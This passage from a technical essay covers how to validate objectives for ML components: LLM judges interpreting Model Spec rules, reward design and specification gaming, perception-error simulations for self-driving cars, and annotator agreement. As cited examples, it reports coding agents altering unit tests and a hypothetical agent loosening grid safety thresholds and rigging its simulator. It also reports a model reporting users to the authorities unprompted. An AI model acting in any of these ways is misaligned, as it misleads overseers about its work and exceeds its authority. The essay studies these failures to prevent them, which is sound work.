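A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Researchers usually describe 0.42 as moderate.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model supplied a detailed list of other subjects. o3 rated the reply compliant because the request was permissible and nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy, and deliberately omitting two well-established theories doesn't meet that standard. Both verdicts are based on the text, which doesn't specify whether an omission at the user's request counts as an inaccuracy, though one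 added sentence or example could clarify this.

The evaluators' strictness also varied between cases. When a reply explained how a bank might assess a loan, o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, but Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the reply. Adjusting an evaluator's scores by a fixed amount therefore can't correct for its strictness.

### Judges from 2026

All of these models are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated either study exactly with newer ones, but related work suggests that the problem persists in better models. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro long written definitions of harmful content. They disagreed 191 times on WildChat conversations. More than 20 of these disagreements arose because a rule against slurs conflicted with an exception for education.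 The definitions also included instructions on how cautiously to treat doubtful cases, but two models could still resolve the same case differently.

The choice of judge also changes the measured violation rate. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges checked GPT-4o's responses in 40 test cases against the absolute rules of its own specification and found violation rates of 22.5, 35 and 42.5 per cent. However, the judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. A panel's ranking of models is therefore safer to use than a rate from any one judge.

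In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) continue the work of He's group with six newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and asked each judge about 500 conversations, both one rule at a time and with all the rules together. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set, the two methods should give the same answer.

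Judges often reached a different verdict on a rule when asked about it alone than when asked about the full set. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when asked only about the rule on regulated advice, but found none when asked about the full set. Depending on the judge, between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules showed a significant shift of this kind, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency in the full set. The largest were often on matters of style, such as being concise or warm, but all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

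Judging the rules together and judging them one at a time gave contradictory results in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of this growth comes simply from asking more questions. A judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant replies on each question will raise at least one false alarm in 68 per cent of conversations after 57 separate questions. The contradictions therefore don't show whether the judge is too lenient about the full set or too strict about single rules, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that no correct answers exist to decide this. They trained one judge to make its verdicts on the full set match its verdicts on single rules, which cut its contradictions from 71 to 38 per cent of conversations. They say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

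This also makes the earlier studies harder to compare. The judges in He's study saw one rule at a time and Zhang's evaluators saw the whole Model Spec, so one group was probably stricter than the other. A team that wants to know how a rule will work in practice should show it to judges in the same form that training or monitoring will use.

Liao and colleagues also built a new loop that rewrites whole sets of rules. A single model, Gemma-4-31B, revises the rules, looks for conversations in which they remain ambiguous, and judges those conversations. The two best versions added rules that set priorities among the other rules and created exemptions from them. With these versions, verdicts went from contradictory to consistent in 18 and 21 per cent of conversations, and from consistent to contradictory in 4 per cent.

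### When every judge is unsure

The judges on He's panel answered yes or no and stated how confident they were, but the entropy counts only the answers, so it can hide doubt. A judge that must choose may be answering almost at random. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, but also allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". These two answers made up between 48 and 100 per cent of responses, depending on the model.

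Adding "unsure" to the options creates a new problem, because the entropy is zero when all five judges answer "unsure", even though none of them could apply the rule.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking readers two questions: does the rule permit this case, and does it prohibit it? Suppose a school rule bars students from using AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself before a test. A reader may well answer no to both questions, which the method counts as half a vote for "permitted". If *x* is the average vote, the score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone clearly agrees and 1 when the average is a half. A panel therefore gets the maximum score whether all its readers are unsure or they are certain but evenly split. The score can also be divided into the part due to individual uncertainty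 and the part due to differences between readers. Unsure readers may only need more context, while readers who are certain of different answers need a decision from the rule's author.

### Unanimous and wrong

More detailed instructions can make a panel of models agree more often on wrong answers. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to classify requirements from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, a US financial regulator, as either checkable by a fixed procedure or needing judgement. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples to the instructions, the models became unanimous on 71 requirements they had previously disputed. They were correct on 57.7 per cent of these, compared with 88.8 per cent of the requirements they had agreed on before the additions.

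A lower score was expected on these 71 requirements because they were the hard cases. Before the change, the majority verdict on them was right only 49.3 per cent of the time, so the detailed instructions did help a little. But answering "fixed procedure" every time would have scored 74.6 per cent. With a different, equally correct set of worked examples, accuracy on the newly unanimous requirements was 75.9 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to judging replies, because a model supplied the reference answers and sorting requirements is a different task. Still, a panel can probably become much more unanimous with little gain in accuracy.

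Models that learned from similar text will also tend to share misreadings. Entropy can't detect a misreading that every judge shares, just as a capture-recapture estimate can't count an issue that no reviewer could have found. The panel of five in He's study came from only three model families, and the 12 readers in the rewriting loop were one model with 12 prompts. In Zhang's study, o3 was both an evaluator and one of the models evaluated. It found the fewest faults, but only slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is no clear sign that it favoured its own company's models.

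In Zhang's data, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Most of the evaluators judged this a breach of the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The models presumably refused because the Model Spec also tells them to be accurate. Whether or not the refusals were a breach, searching only for disagreement between the models would have missed this possible conflict in the rules, because all five behaved alike.

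Few studies have compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people. Dong and colleagues simulated stakeholders with a language model and found a substantial correlation with disagreement among real people, though they tested only university policies on speech. Their result supports using models to decide which rules people should review first. A team that has time for people to read 200 cases might take 150 from those with the most disagreement and 50 at random from those where the models were unanimous. The unanimous cases are included because only they can reveal a misreading that all the models share.

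### How OpenAI reviews its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes and revises the document. Any employee can comment or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams have given their views. A broad group from different functions approves the final wording. OpenAI publishes the text under an open licence and collects outside comments through feedback forms, published criticism and organised public consultation. Many changes have come from this feedback, and others start from ambiguities that staff notice during development, where two reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. The company has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, partly to check whether models interpret the text as intended.

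Much as in the exercises in the previous section, a good rule should let one reader take a realistic request and write a reply that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule, apart from some borderline judgement calls. OpenAI reports that people can often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely enough.

This process has a wider range of readers than the SMIRK inspections did, but its description includes no stage at which reviewers record their own interpretation before seeing anyone else's. An open comment thread won't reveal differences in interpretation that nobody has noticed, so a private poll on a dozen borderline requests would be useful and easy to add.

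Many rules come with short examples that pair a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, usually for a difficult request near the boundary. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides it, while the non-compliant one first makes the user justify the venture. Such an example settles a question that a general rule against moralising would leave open, but readers can still disagree about how far it extends. Zhang and colleagues treat the tobacco plan as directly comparable to the vaccine essay and conclude that the models should have written the essay. Another reader could object that a business plan need not contain a false statement, while the essay would have to argue for one. Two examples, one on each side of such a distinction, would help more than several on the same side.

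### Rules or reasons

OpenAI's Model Spec contains both principles and explicit rules. Some rules are limits that no user or developer can override, and others are defaults that they can change. When instructions conflict, a ranking determines which one applies, and a statement of the company's goals helps when the text is unclear. In its current constitution for Claude, from January 2026, Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons and trusting the model's judgement, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Liao and colleagues chose the Model Spec for their tests partly because it has an explicit hierarchy and clearer headings for its rules.

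OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine how to weigh one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and outsiders couldn't debate where the boundary lay. An explicit rule also gives users a basis for complaint, and anyone who wants to change it has to do so openly. Another argument for rules is that a model usually sees a single conversation and rarely knows who the user is or what other safeguards exist. People writing a rule can consider these factors in advance.

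One argument for giving reasons along with rules is that they help a model handle requests nobody foresaw. For example, a rule against giving medical advice doesn't cover a user who describes an emergency and has no phone signal. A model given the rule's purpose, which is to protect patients from bad advice, has some basis for deciding what to do. Without it, the model must either apply the rule where it does harm or ignore it. Reasons can also help different readers interpret a rule the same way. He and colleagues point out that courts can consult the records of a law's drafting, and that Constitutional AI has no equivalent. Explaining the rules in the constitution partly fills this gap.

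However, reasons leave more room for a confident mistake. GPT-4, for example, had a reason for keeping the couple in the lift. He and colleagues also mention reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral acts, though Anthropic had not explicitly told it to. They suggest that a broad principle about reducing risks to humanity could encourage such behaviour, but admit that a causal link is hard to establish.

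The two companies differ mainly in emphasis, since OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters as models act more independently. For a safety system, the choice probably depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A firm rule is better where one mistake could be catastrophic, as with help in making a weapon, even though it will block some harmless requests. Giving reasons should work better where mistakes are small and situations vary widely. The He, Zhang and Liao groups did not compare the two styles directly. A team could do so by giving one panel a rule alone and another the same rule with its reason, then comparing both panels' verdicts with those of the rule's writer.

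### Leaving a rule open on purpose

Not every disagreement needs fixing. Dong and colleagues note that flexible wording lets a law adapt to new technology and lets officials treat different cases differently. Their data from two large public discussions don't support the common claim that vague wording also helps opponents compromise. More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, and seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

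A vague rule also does more harm in an AI system than in a legal system. When a judge misreads a vague statute, the loser can appeal, and the higher court's ruling guides later cases. He et al. observe that language model training has no comparable safeguard. A model may apply its reading of a vague rule in millions of conversations before anyone reviews one.

"Be warm" can probably stay open, because different readings of it change the tone of replies but seldom their safety. The rule on regulated advice should not stay open, given what happened with the melatonin question. For each rule with high entropy, a team can check whether any reply that the different readings would allow could hurt someone. If none could, the team can record that the openness is deliberate. Otherwise, the rule's author has to choose a reading, or name a person who will review the doubtful cases and turn each decision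 into a new example.

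## Testing whether meeting the objective gives the wanted behaviour

An objective can be unsafe even when every reader agrees on what it means. A team can check for this by assuming that the component meets the objective and working out what would follow. For a detector, this means putting an imitation that meets the objective into a simulated car. For a reward function, it means comparing the scores that good and bad behaviour would earn. Neither test needs a trained model, so a team can run them while the objective is still easy to change.

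### A detector that only just passes

Paterson and colleagues list simulation as one of AMLAS's ways to validate translated requirements, but they don't discuss where the permitted errors should fall, even though the result can depend almost entirely on that.

Suppose a car is approaching another car that has stopped in its lane. The team simulates the road and both cars, and runs the real tracking and braking software. It replaces the detector with a stand-in, a short program that reads the stopped car's true position from the simulator and passes it to the tracker, except in frames where the team has set it to report nothing. Suppose also that the requirement allows the detector to miss the car in 7 per cent of frames. If the approach lasts 200 frames, the stand-in can miss the car in 14 of them and still comply.

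*The missing link* (2021) and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* analyse a case like this. The tracker keeps track of a car through short gaps in detection, but drops it after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. A single run of 14 misses can therefore be fatal, while two separate runs of nine, 18 misses in total, do no harm. This means the car can crash even when the 7 per cent requirement is met. The team will see this as soon as the stand-in makes all its misses in a row, just when the car needs to brake.

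Scattering the misses at random would hide the problem. If the stand-in missed each frame independently with a probability of 7 per cent, the chance of missing 14 particular frames in a row would be about 7 in 10<sup>17</sup>. A real detector's misses tend to cluster, so it is far more likely to produce such a run. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to place 14 misses among 200 frames, too many to try, but only 187 of them form one unbroken run, and a team can simulate all of those in an afternoon.

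The test should also run each scenario with a perfect detector. If the car still crashes, something other than the detector is at fault. Because real errors can coincide, the stand-in detector should make its other permitted errors at the same time, each as large as allowed. For example, it could report the stopped car as slightly farther away than it is.

When the worst pattern causes a crash, the team can forbid that pattern, in this case by allowing no more than eight misses in a row at that range. Or it can try to show that the pattern almost never occurs, which requires data on how a real detector fails. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded driving data to build a statistical model of a perception system's errors, then tests the open-source driving software Apollo with it. Such a model helps to judge one particular detector, whereas the stand-in that only just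 complies tests the requirement itself, and so covers every detector it would allow.

A team can also start from the failure it wants to prevent and work back to the requirement. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) mentions research that verified how much perception error a car could tolerate in a simple scenario before colliding. The team could use that figure as the limit in the requirement.

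### Injecting errors at a junction

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered what a simulated car perceived before its control software received the information. The car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars, travelling at up to 54 km/h, had the right of way. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six kinds:

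- a crossing car disappears
- a car appears that isn't there
- a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide goes blind
- the information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late
- the positions of the other cars rotate by 5 to 25 degrees
- the distances of the other cars are wrong by up to 100 per cent

The first five significantly raised the odds of a collision. The wrong distances did not, but they reduced the gap to the nearest car, which a team that counted only crashes would have missed. The result for phantom cars supports setting a separate limit on false detections, as SR2 does.

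Each error could be intermittent or permanent. At a setting of 10 per cent, an intermittent error affects about a tenth of the moments in every run, while a permanent one affects a tenth of the runs from start to finish. The average error rate is the same, so both would meet or fail a requirement that limits only the average. The pooled reading of SR1 has the same weakness. Nascimento and colleagues tested only one junction, and they chose their settings to cover a broad range of errors. A team validating a requirement would have to replace those settings with its own limits.

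Even a brief gap in detection can lead to a collision. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 per cent of the highway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At ten frames a second, a gap like this lasts about five frames. A requirement to detect the vehicle in 95 per cent of frames allows 1,800 misses an hour, enough for 360 such gaps. Keeping the vehicle in the controller's memory for another second might avoid most of these crashes, and may be cheaper than improving the detector.

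Simulations built around the worst case don't show how often harm would occur. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for weaknesses in Apollo's perception and then examined 1,200 simulated drives. Only 11 ended badly, eight of them in collisions. In one, Apollo never detected a deer at a junction. Most perception errors evidently have no consequences, which is another reason to place them deliberately.

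### The upside-down block

For a component that learns from rewards, the team has to ask which behaviour earns the most reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside when the arm was not touching it. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over and leaving it there, without stacking it.

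If the blocks are the same size, the underside of the red block is one block's height above the table whether the block is stacked on another or lying upside down on the table. The two behaviours therefore earn about the same reward, but stacking requires grasping, lifting and carefully placing the block, while flipping it is much easier. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it will usually reach the easier solution first.

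As a written requirement, "underside high" has two readings, and the designer thought of only one. A reviewer looking for behaviour that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose might have found the other in an hour. Training does the same search automatically over a great many attempts. To close the loophole, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red block's top to be above its underside, and its underside to line up with the top of the blue block. They warn that it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

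A better learning algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one never reaches. A reward that has produced good behaviour for years may therefore fail after the algorithm is upgraded, even though the reward itself hasn't changed.

Language models that write software now provide examples beyond simple laboratory tasks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program, to improve their benchmark results. A reward based on the number of tests passed is the same whether the agent corrects the program or weakens the tests.

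Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers can patch any failure they know about, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Keeping the tests and the simulator where the agent can't change them would stop it from altering the simulator, but not from loosening the thresholds.

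### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Pencil-and-paper checks can reveal some faults in a reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks and apply them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examine ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

| Check | What the designer asks | Finding or example |
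|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a method as well as for the outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | Would people rank two drives the same way? | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before parking scores higher? | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Loopholes | Does training produce bad behaviour that the reward encourages? | No blatant case, but a racing car kept to the middle of the track |
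| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repairs |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until training worked? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

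Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault, while the other four are warnings.

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that should help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. It speeds up learning, because otherwise the system may get no useful signal until the end of a drive. But a bonus for staying near the centre also discourages the car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

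The check on risk tolerance takes a short calculation. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a toy reward of 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a share *p* of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, the average score is

$$10p - 50(1-p)$$

This is zero when *p* is 5/6, so driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. The penalty would have to be about a million to lower that threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips.

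The published reward functions were hardly better than the toy example. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, so it is unfair to judge it this way. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

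Designers keep the penalty low because a system that is still learning crashes constantly, and with a penalty of a million it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The team can then write the true value into the objective and treat the smaller values as a temporary aid to training.

These research projects are several years old, and their results may have little bearing on the rewards that companies use today. But the checks still work, and a team can do the first three in an afternoon.

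### Tuning a reward until it works

Designing a reward by trial and error resembles testing, in that the designer trains a system, watches it and corrects the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what this process produces. The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

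The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as how much it discounts later rewards, and ranked the rewards again. The correlations between the two rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, but would have been close to 1 if the quality of a reward did not depend on the setting. With one reward, changing only the discount setting made agents do about seven times better. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

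Next, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53 per cent) submitted a reward that, for at least some positions of the food and water, was highest for behaviour they did not want. The share of valid rewards fell from 83 per cent when the food and water were in adjacent corners to 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed the failures that appeared only in opposite corners.

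Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted it. They had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted a reward that scored about 1,000.

Most of the faulty rewards arose because participants rated how good each state was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. One reward function gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible, but a hungry agent that stays at the water keeps collecting 0.3, while one that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1 for every step back to the water. The best behaviour under this reward is therefore to stand at the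 water and drink for ever.

The grid is a toy problem, and an hour is a short time. A professional team would have more time, but its task would be far harder to check, because nobody can calculate the best possible behaviour for a car in traffic. A team that tunes a reward should at least keep a separate measure of success that it never tunes, and test the final reward in new layouts and with a second algorithm.

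### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

Few people can say how many points a near miss should cost, but most can say which of two drives was better. This makes it possible to check a reward without training anything. People rank pairs of behaviours, the team calculates which of each pair the reward scores higher, and the two sets of answers are compared. Knox and colleagues look for any single disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues measure how much agreement there is, with what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (a trajectory is a record of one run):

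$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the people and the reward rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

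In the toy reward example, Muslimani and colleagues add a fourth option, driving with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and assume that people would rather stay parked than take that risk. The last column shows the effect of doubling the crash penalty.

| Behaviour | People's ranking | Score if a crash costs 50 | Score if a crash costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the trip | 1st | 10 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 2nd | 0 | 0 |
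| Drive with a 10% chance of a crash | 3rd | 4 | −1 |
| Crash | 4th | −50 | −100 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. With the original penalty, the reward orders one pair differently from people, because the risky drive scores 4 and parking scores 0. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With the doubled penalty, the orderings match for all six pairs, and the coefficient is 1.

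The second reward is still dangerous. Repeating the risk-tolerance calculation shows that driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. The coefficient doesn't reflect this because nobody asked people about smaller risks. If the team adds a drive with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, the reward gives it 8.9, well above parking, and people who object to that risk will disagree. A perfect coefficient therefore shows agreement only on the pairs in the set. The coefficient also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns two slightly different lane changes or a crash, so a team should read the list of disagreements before looking at the coefficient.

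Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers choose reward functions. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 runs, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the food-and-water task. They picked the better one 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes.

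Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The expert's preferences came from one of the researchers, who had judged 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still laborious, since participants who saw the coefficient adjusted them 44 times on average and the others 50 times.

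The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a formula that a computer can optimise, so that a reward model learns directly from the preferences. This saves labour, but training raises the coefficient on the pairs it uses, so it no longer works as a check on those pairs. A team that uses this method needs to keep some ranked pairs out of training for validation.

### What AMLAS-RL adds to the safety case

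A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For supervised learning, much of the evidence under AMLAS concerns datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes AMLAS-RL, an extension for systems that learn from rewards. Because these systems generate their own data as they act, AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with three separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The development log records the reward function, and the verifiers judge the system by measures other than its reward, preferably in scenarios that could expose a loophole. When the system fails in use, the log has to record the sequence of events that led up to the failure.

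The worked example is a small delivery vehicle that must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. It met all three requirements in 500 random trials, reaching the goal 60.8 per cent of the time, spending an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and colliding in 5.4 per cent of trials. The verifiers then ran 250 trials in which it started close to the obstacle. It failed two of the requirements in these trials, reaching the goal only 57.6 per cent of the time and averaging 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Under the guidance, the team must then go back and revise its plans.

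Even the pass was doubtful. The requirement was that every mission take fewer than 20 steps, and an average of 15.5 doesn't show that. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent could also easily score 60.8 per cent in 500 trials.

The published formulas also show why a second person should check a reward. The reward is the progress towards the goal minus a penalty, and the penalty for a collision is printed as −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed rewards the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. Two of the properties for formal verification have the codes for "goal" and "collision" swapped, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The vehicle seldom collided, so these errors are probably in the paper and not in the software. Calculating the score of a single crash, as in Knox and colleagues' second check, would have quickly revealed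 the sign error.

### Wrong simulators, missing scenarios and mistaken people

If errors are injected after the perception stage, the simulator doesn't have to produce convincing camera images, but it must still model the brakes, tyres and other drivers accurately. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real ones do, the system can meet a requirement in simulation that it would fail on the road. The danger is greater for a learning system, which may learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the faulty physics allowed. Repeating a few of the simulated runs on a test track, including some of the worst, would show whether the simulated and real results agree.

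A simulator also tests only the scenarios that somebody puts into it, and people are poor judges of which ones matter. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving situations in which a proposed reward might lead to bad behaviour, and shows them to the designer. The method improved the reward faster than choosing situations at random or picking ones that looked difficult. One revealing case, which few testers would have prioritised, was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the automated car to crash. Automatic search can still only vary what the simulator contains, so it won't find the hazard of a fallen power line if nobody has modelled one.

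The comparison of rankings depends on people's rankings being right. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead designers if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. People can also be sincere but mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and human evaluators rewarded the hand.

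People can also misjudge a drive from a video because a rare danger may not appear in it. Suppose one car slows down as it passes a parked van and another doesn't, and no child runs out in either clip. Many people would prefer the second drive because it is quicker and smoother. A reward that ranked the drives the same way would get a high coefficient and teach the car to take the risk. It would help to tell the judges how often a child runs out, or to show them the one drive in a thousand where it happens.

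## Checking the labels and automated graders that stand in for human judgement

Nobody can check every output of a component, so testers compare most outputs with stored labels or have an automated grader, usually a language model, assess them. The component is then judged by those labels and assessments, so any mistake in them becomes part of its real objective.

A labelling mistake that all annotators share does more damage than random mistakes. If annotators mislabel 3 per cent of a test set at random, a perfect detector scores about 97 per cent, and somebody may investigate the disagreements. If they all follow the same faulty instruction, as with the unmarked wheelchair users, a detector with the same fault can score 100 per cent, while a better detector scores lower.

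### Cases that the instructions leave open

Suppose the annotation instructions have separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists, and a picture shows a woman pushing her bicycle across the road. One annotator labels her a pedestrian because she is walking, another labels her a cyclist, and a third draws separate boxes around her and the bicycle. If a self-driving car uses the label to predict movement, "pedestrian" is the best choice, because she will move at walking pace and can stop at any moment. The annotators can't work this out unless someone tells them what the label is for.

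Partly hidden people cause a different problem, because annotators may not box them the same way. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed specialists in automated driving for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), and one warned that annotators interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts" in different ways. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a man's body. One annotator boxes his upper half, while another estimates where his feet are and boxes all of him. If the boxes are equally wide, their intersection over union is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that boxes the whole man would only just count as correct against the first annotator's label, and it would fail if the parked car hid 60 per cent of him. A car that estimates distance from the height of the box would also place him twice as far away as he is if it used the half-height box.

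The interviewees had encountered other unresolved cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The people responsible for the objective need to decide each case, preferably illustrating the decision with one picture that belongs in the category and one that doesn't.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find such cases, a team can have two annotators label the same images separately. Like the Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for the three evaluators of the Model Spec, Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

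$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

In this invented example, two annotators label 1,000 road users.

| | B: pedestrian | B: other |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 60 | 30 |
| A: other | 10 | 900 |

They agree on 960, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.96. A chooses "pedestrian" 9 per cent of the time and B 7 per cent, which gives a chance agreement of 0.09 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.93 = 0.853. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.73.

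The table is more informative than the kappa. The annotators disagreed about 40 of the 100 road users that at least one of them called a pedestrian. Only A used the label in 30 of those cases, and only B in the other 10. Careless mistakes would probably be split more evenly, so A may well be using a broader definition of "pedestrian".

Kappa is easy to misread. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, equates a kappa of 0.8 between its own researchers with 80 per cent agreement. That would be true only if they never agreed by chance. If they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means they actually agreed 90 per cent of the time. Kappa also measures agreement only on the choice of label. Two annotators can both choose "pedestrian" and still draw very different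 boxes, so the team has to compare the boxes separately.

### What automotive suppliers report

Both papers appear to draw on the same 19 interviews, with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, so they aren't independent evidence. In more than 15 of the interviews, participants mentioned rare cases that the instructions didn't cover, ambiguous instructions and a shortage of resources. One data scientist said that instructions can't be both concise and complete.

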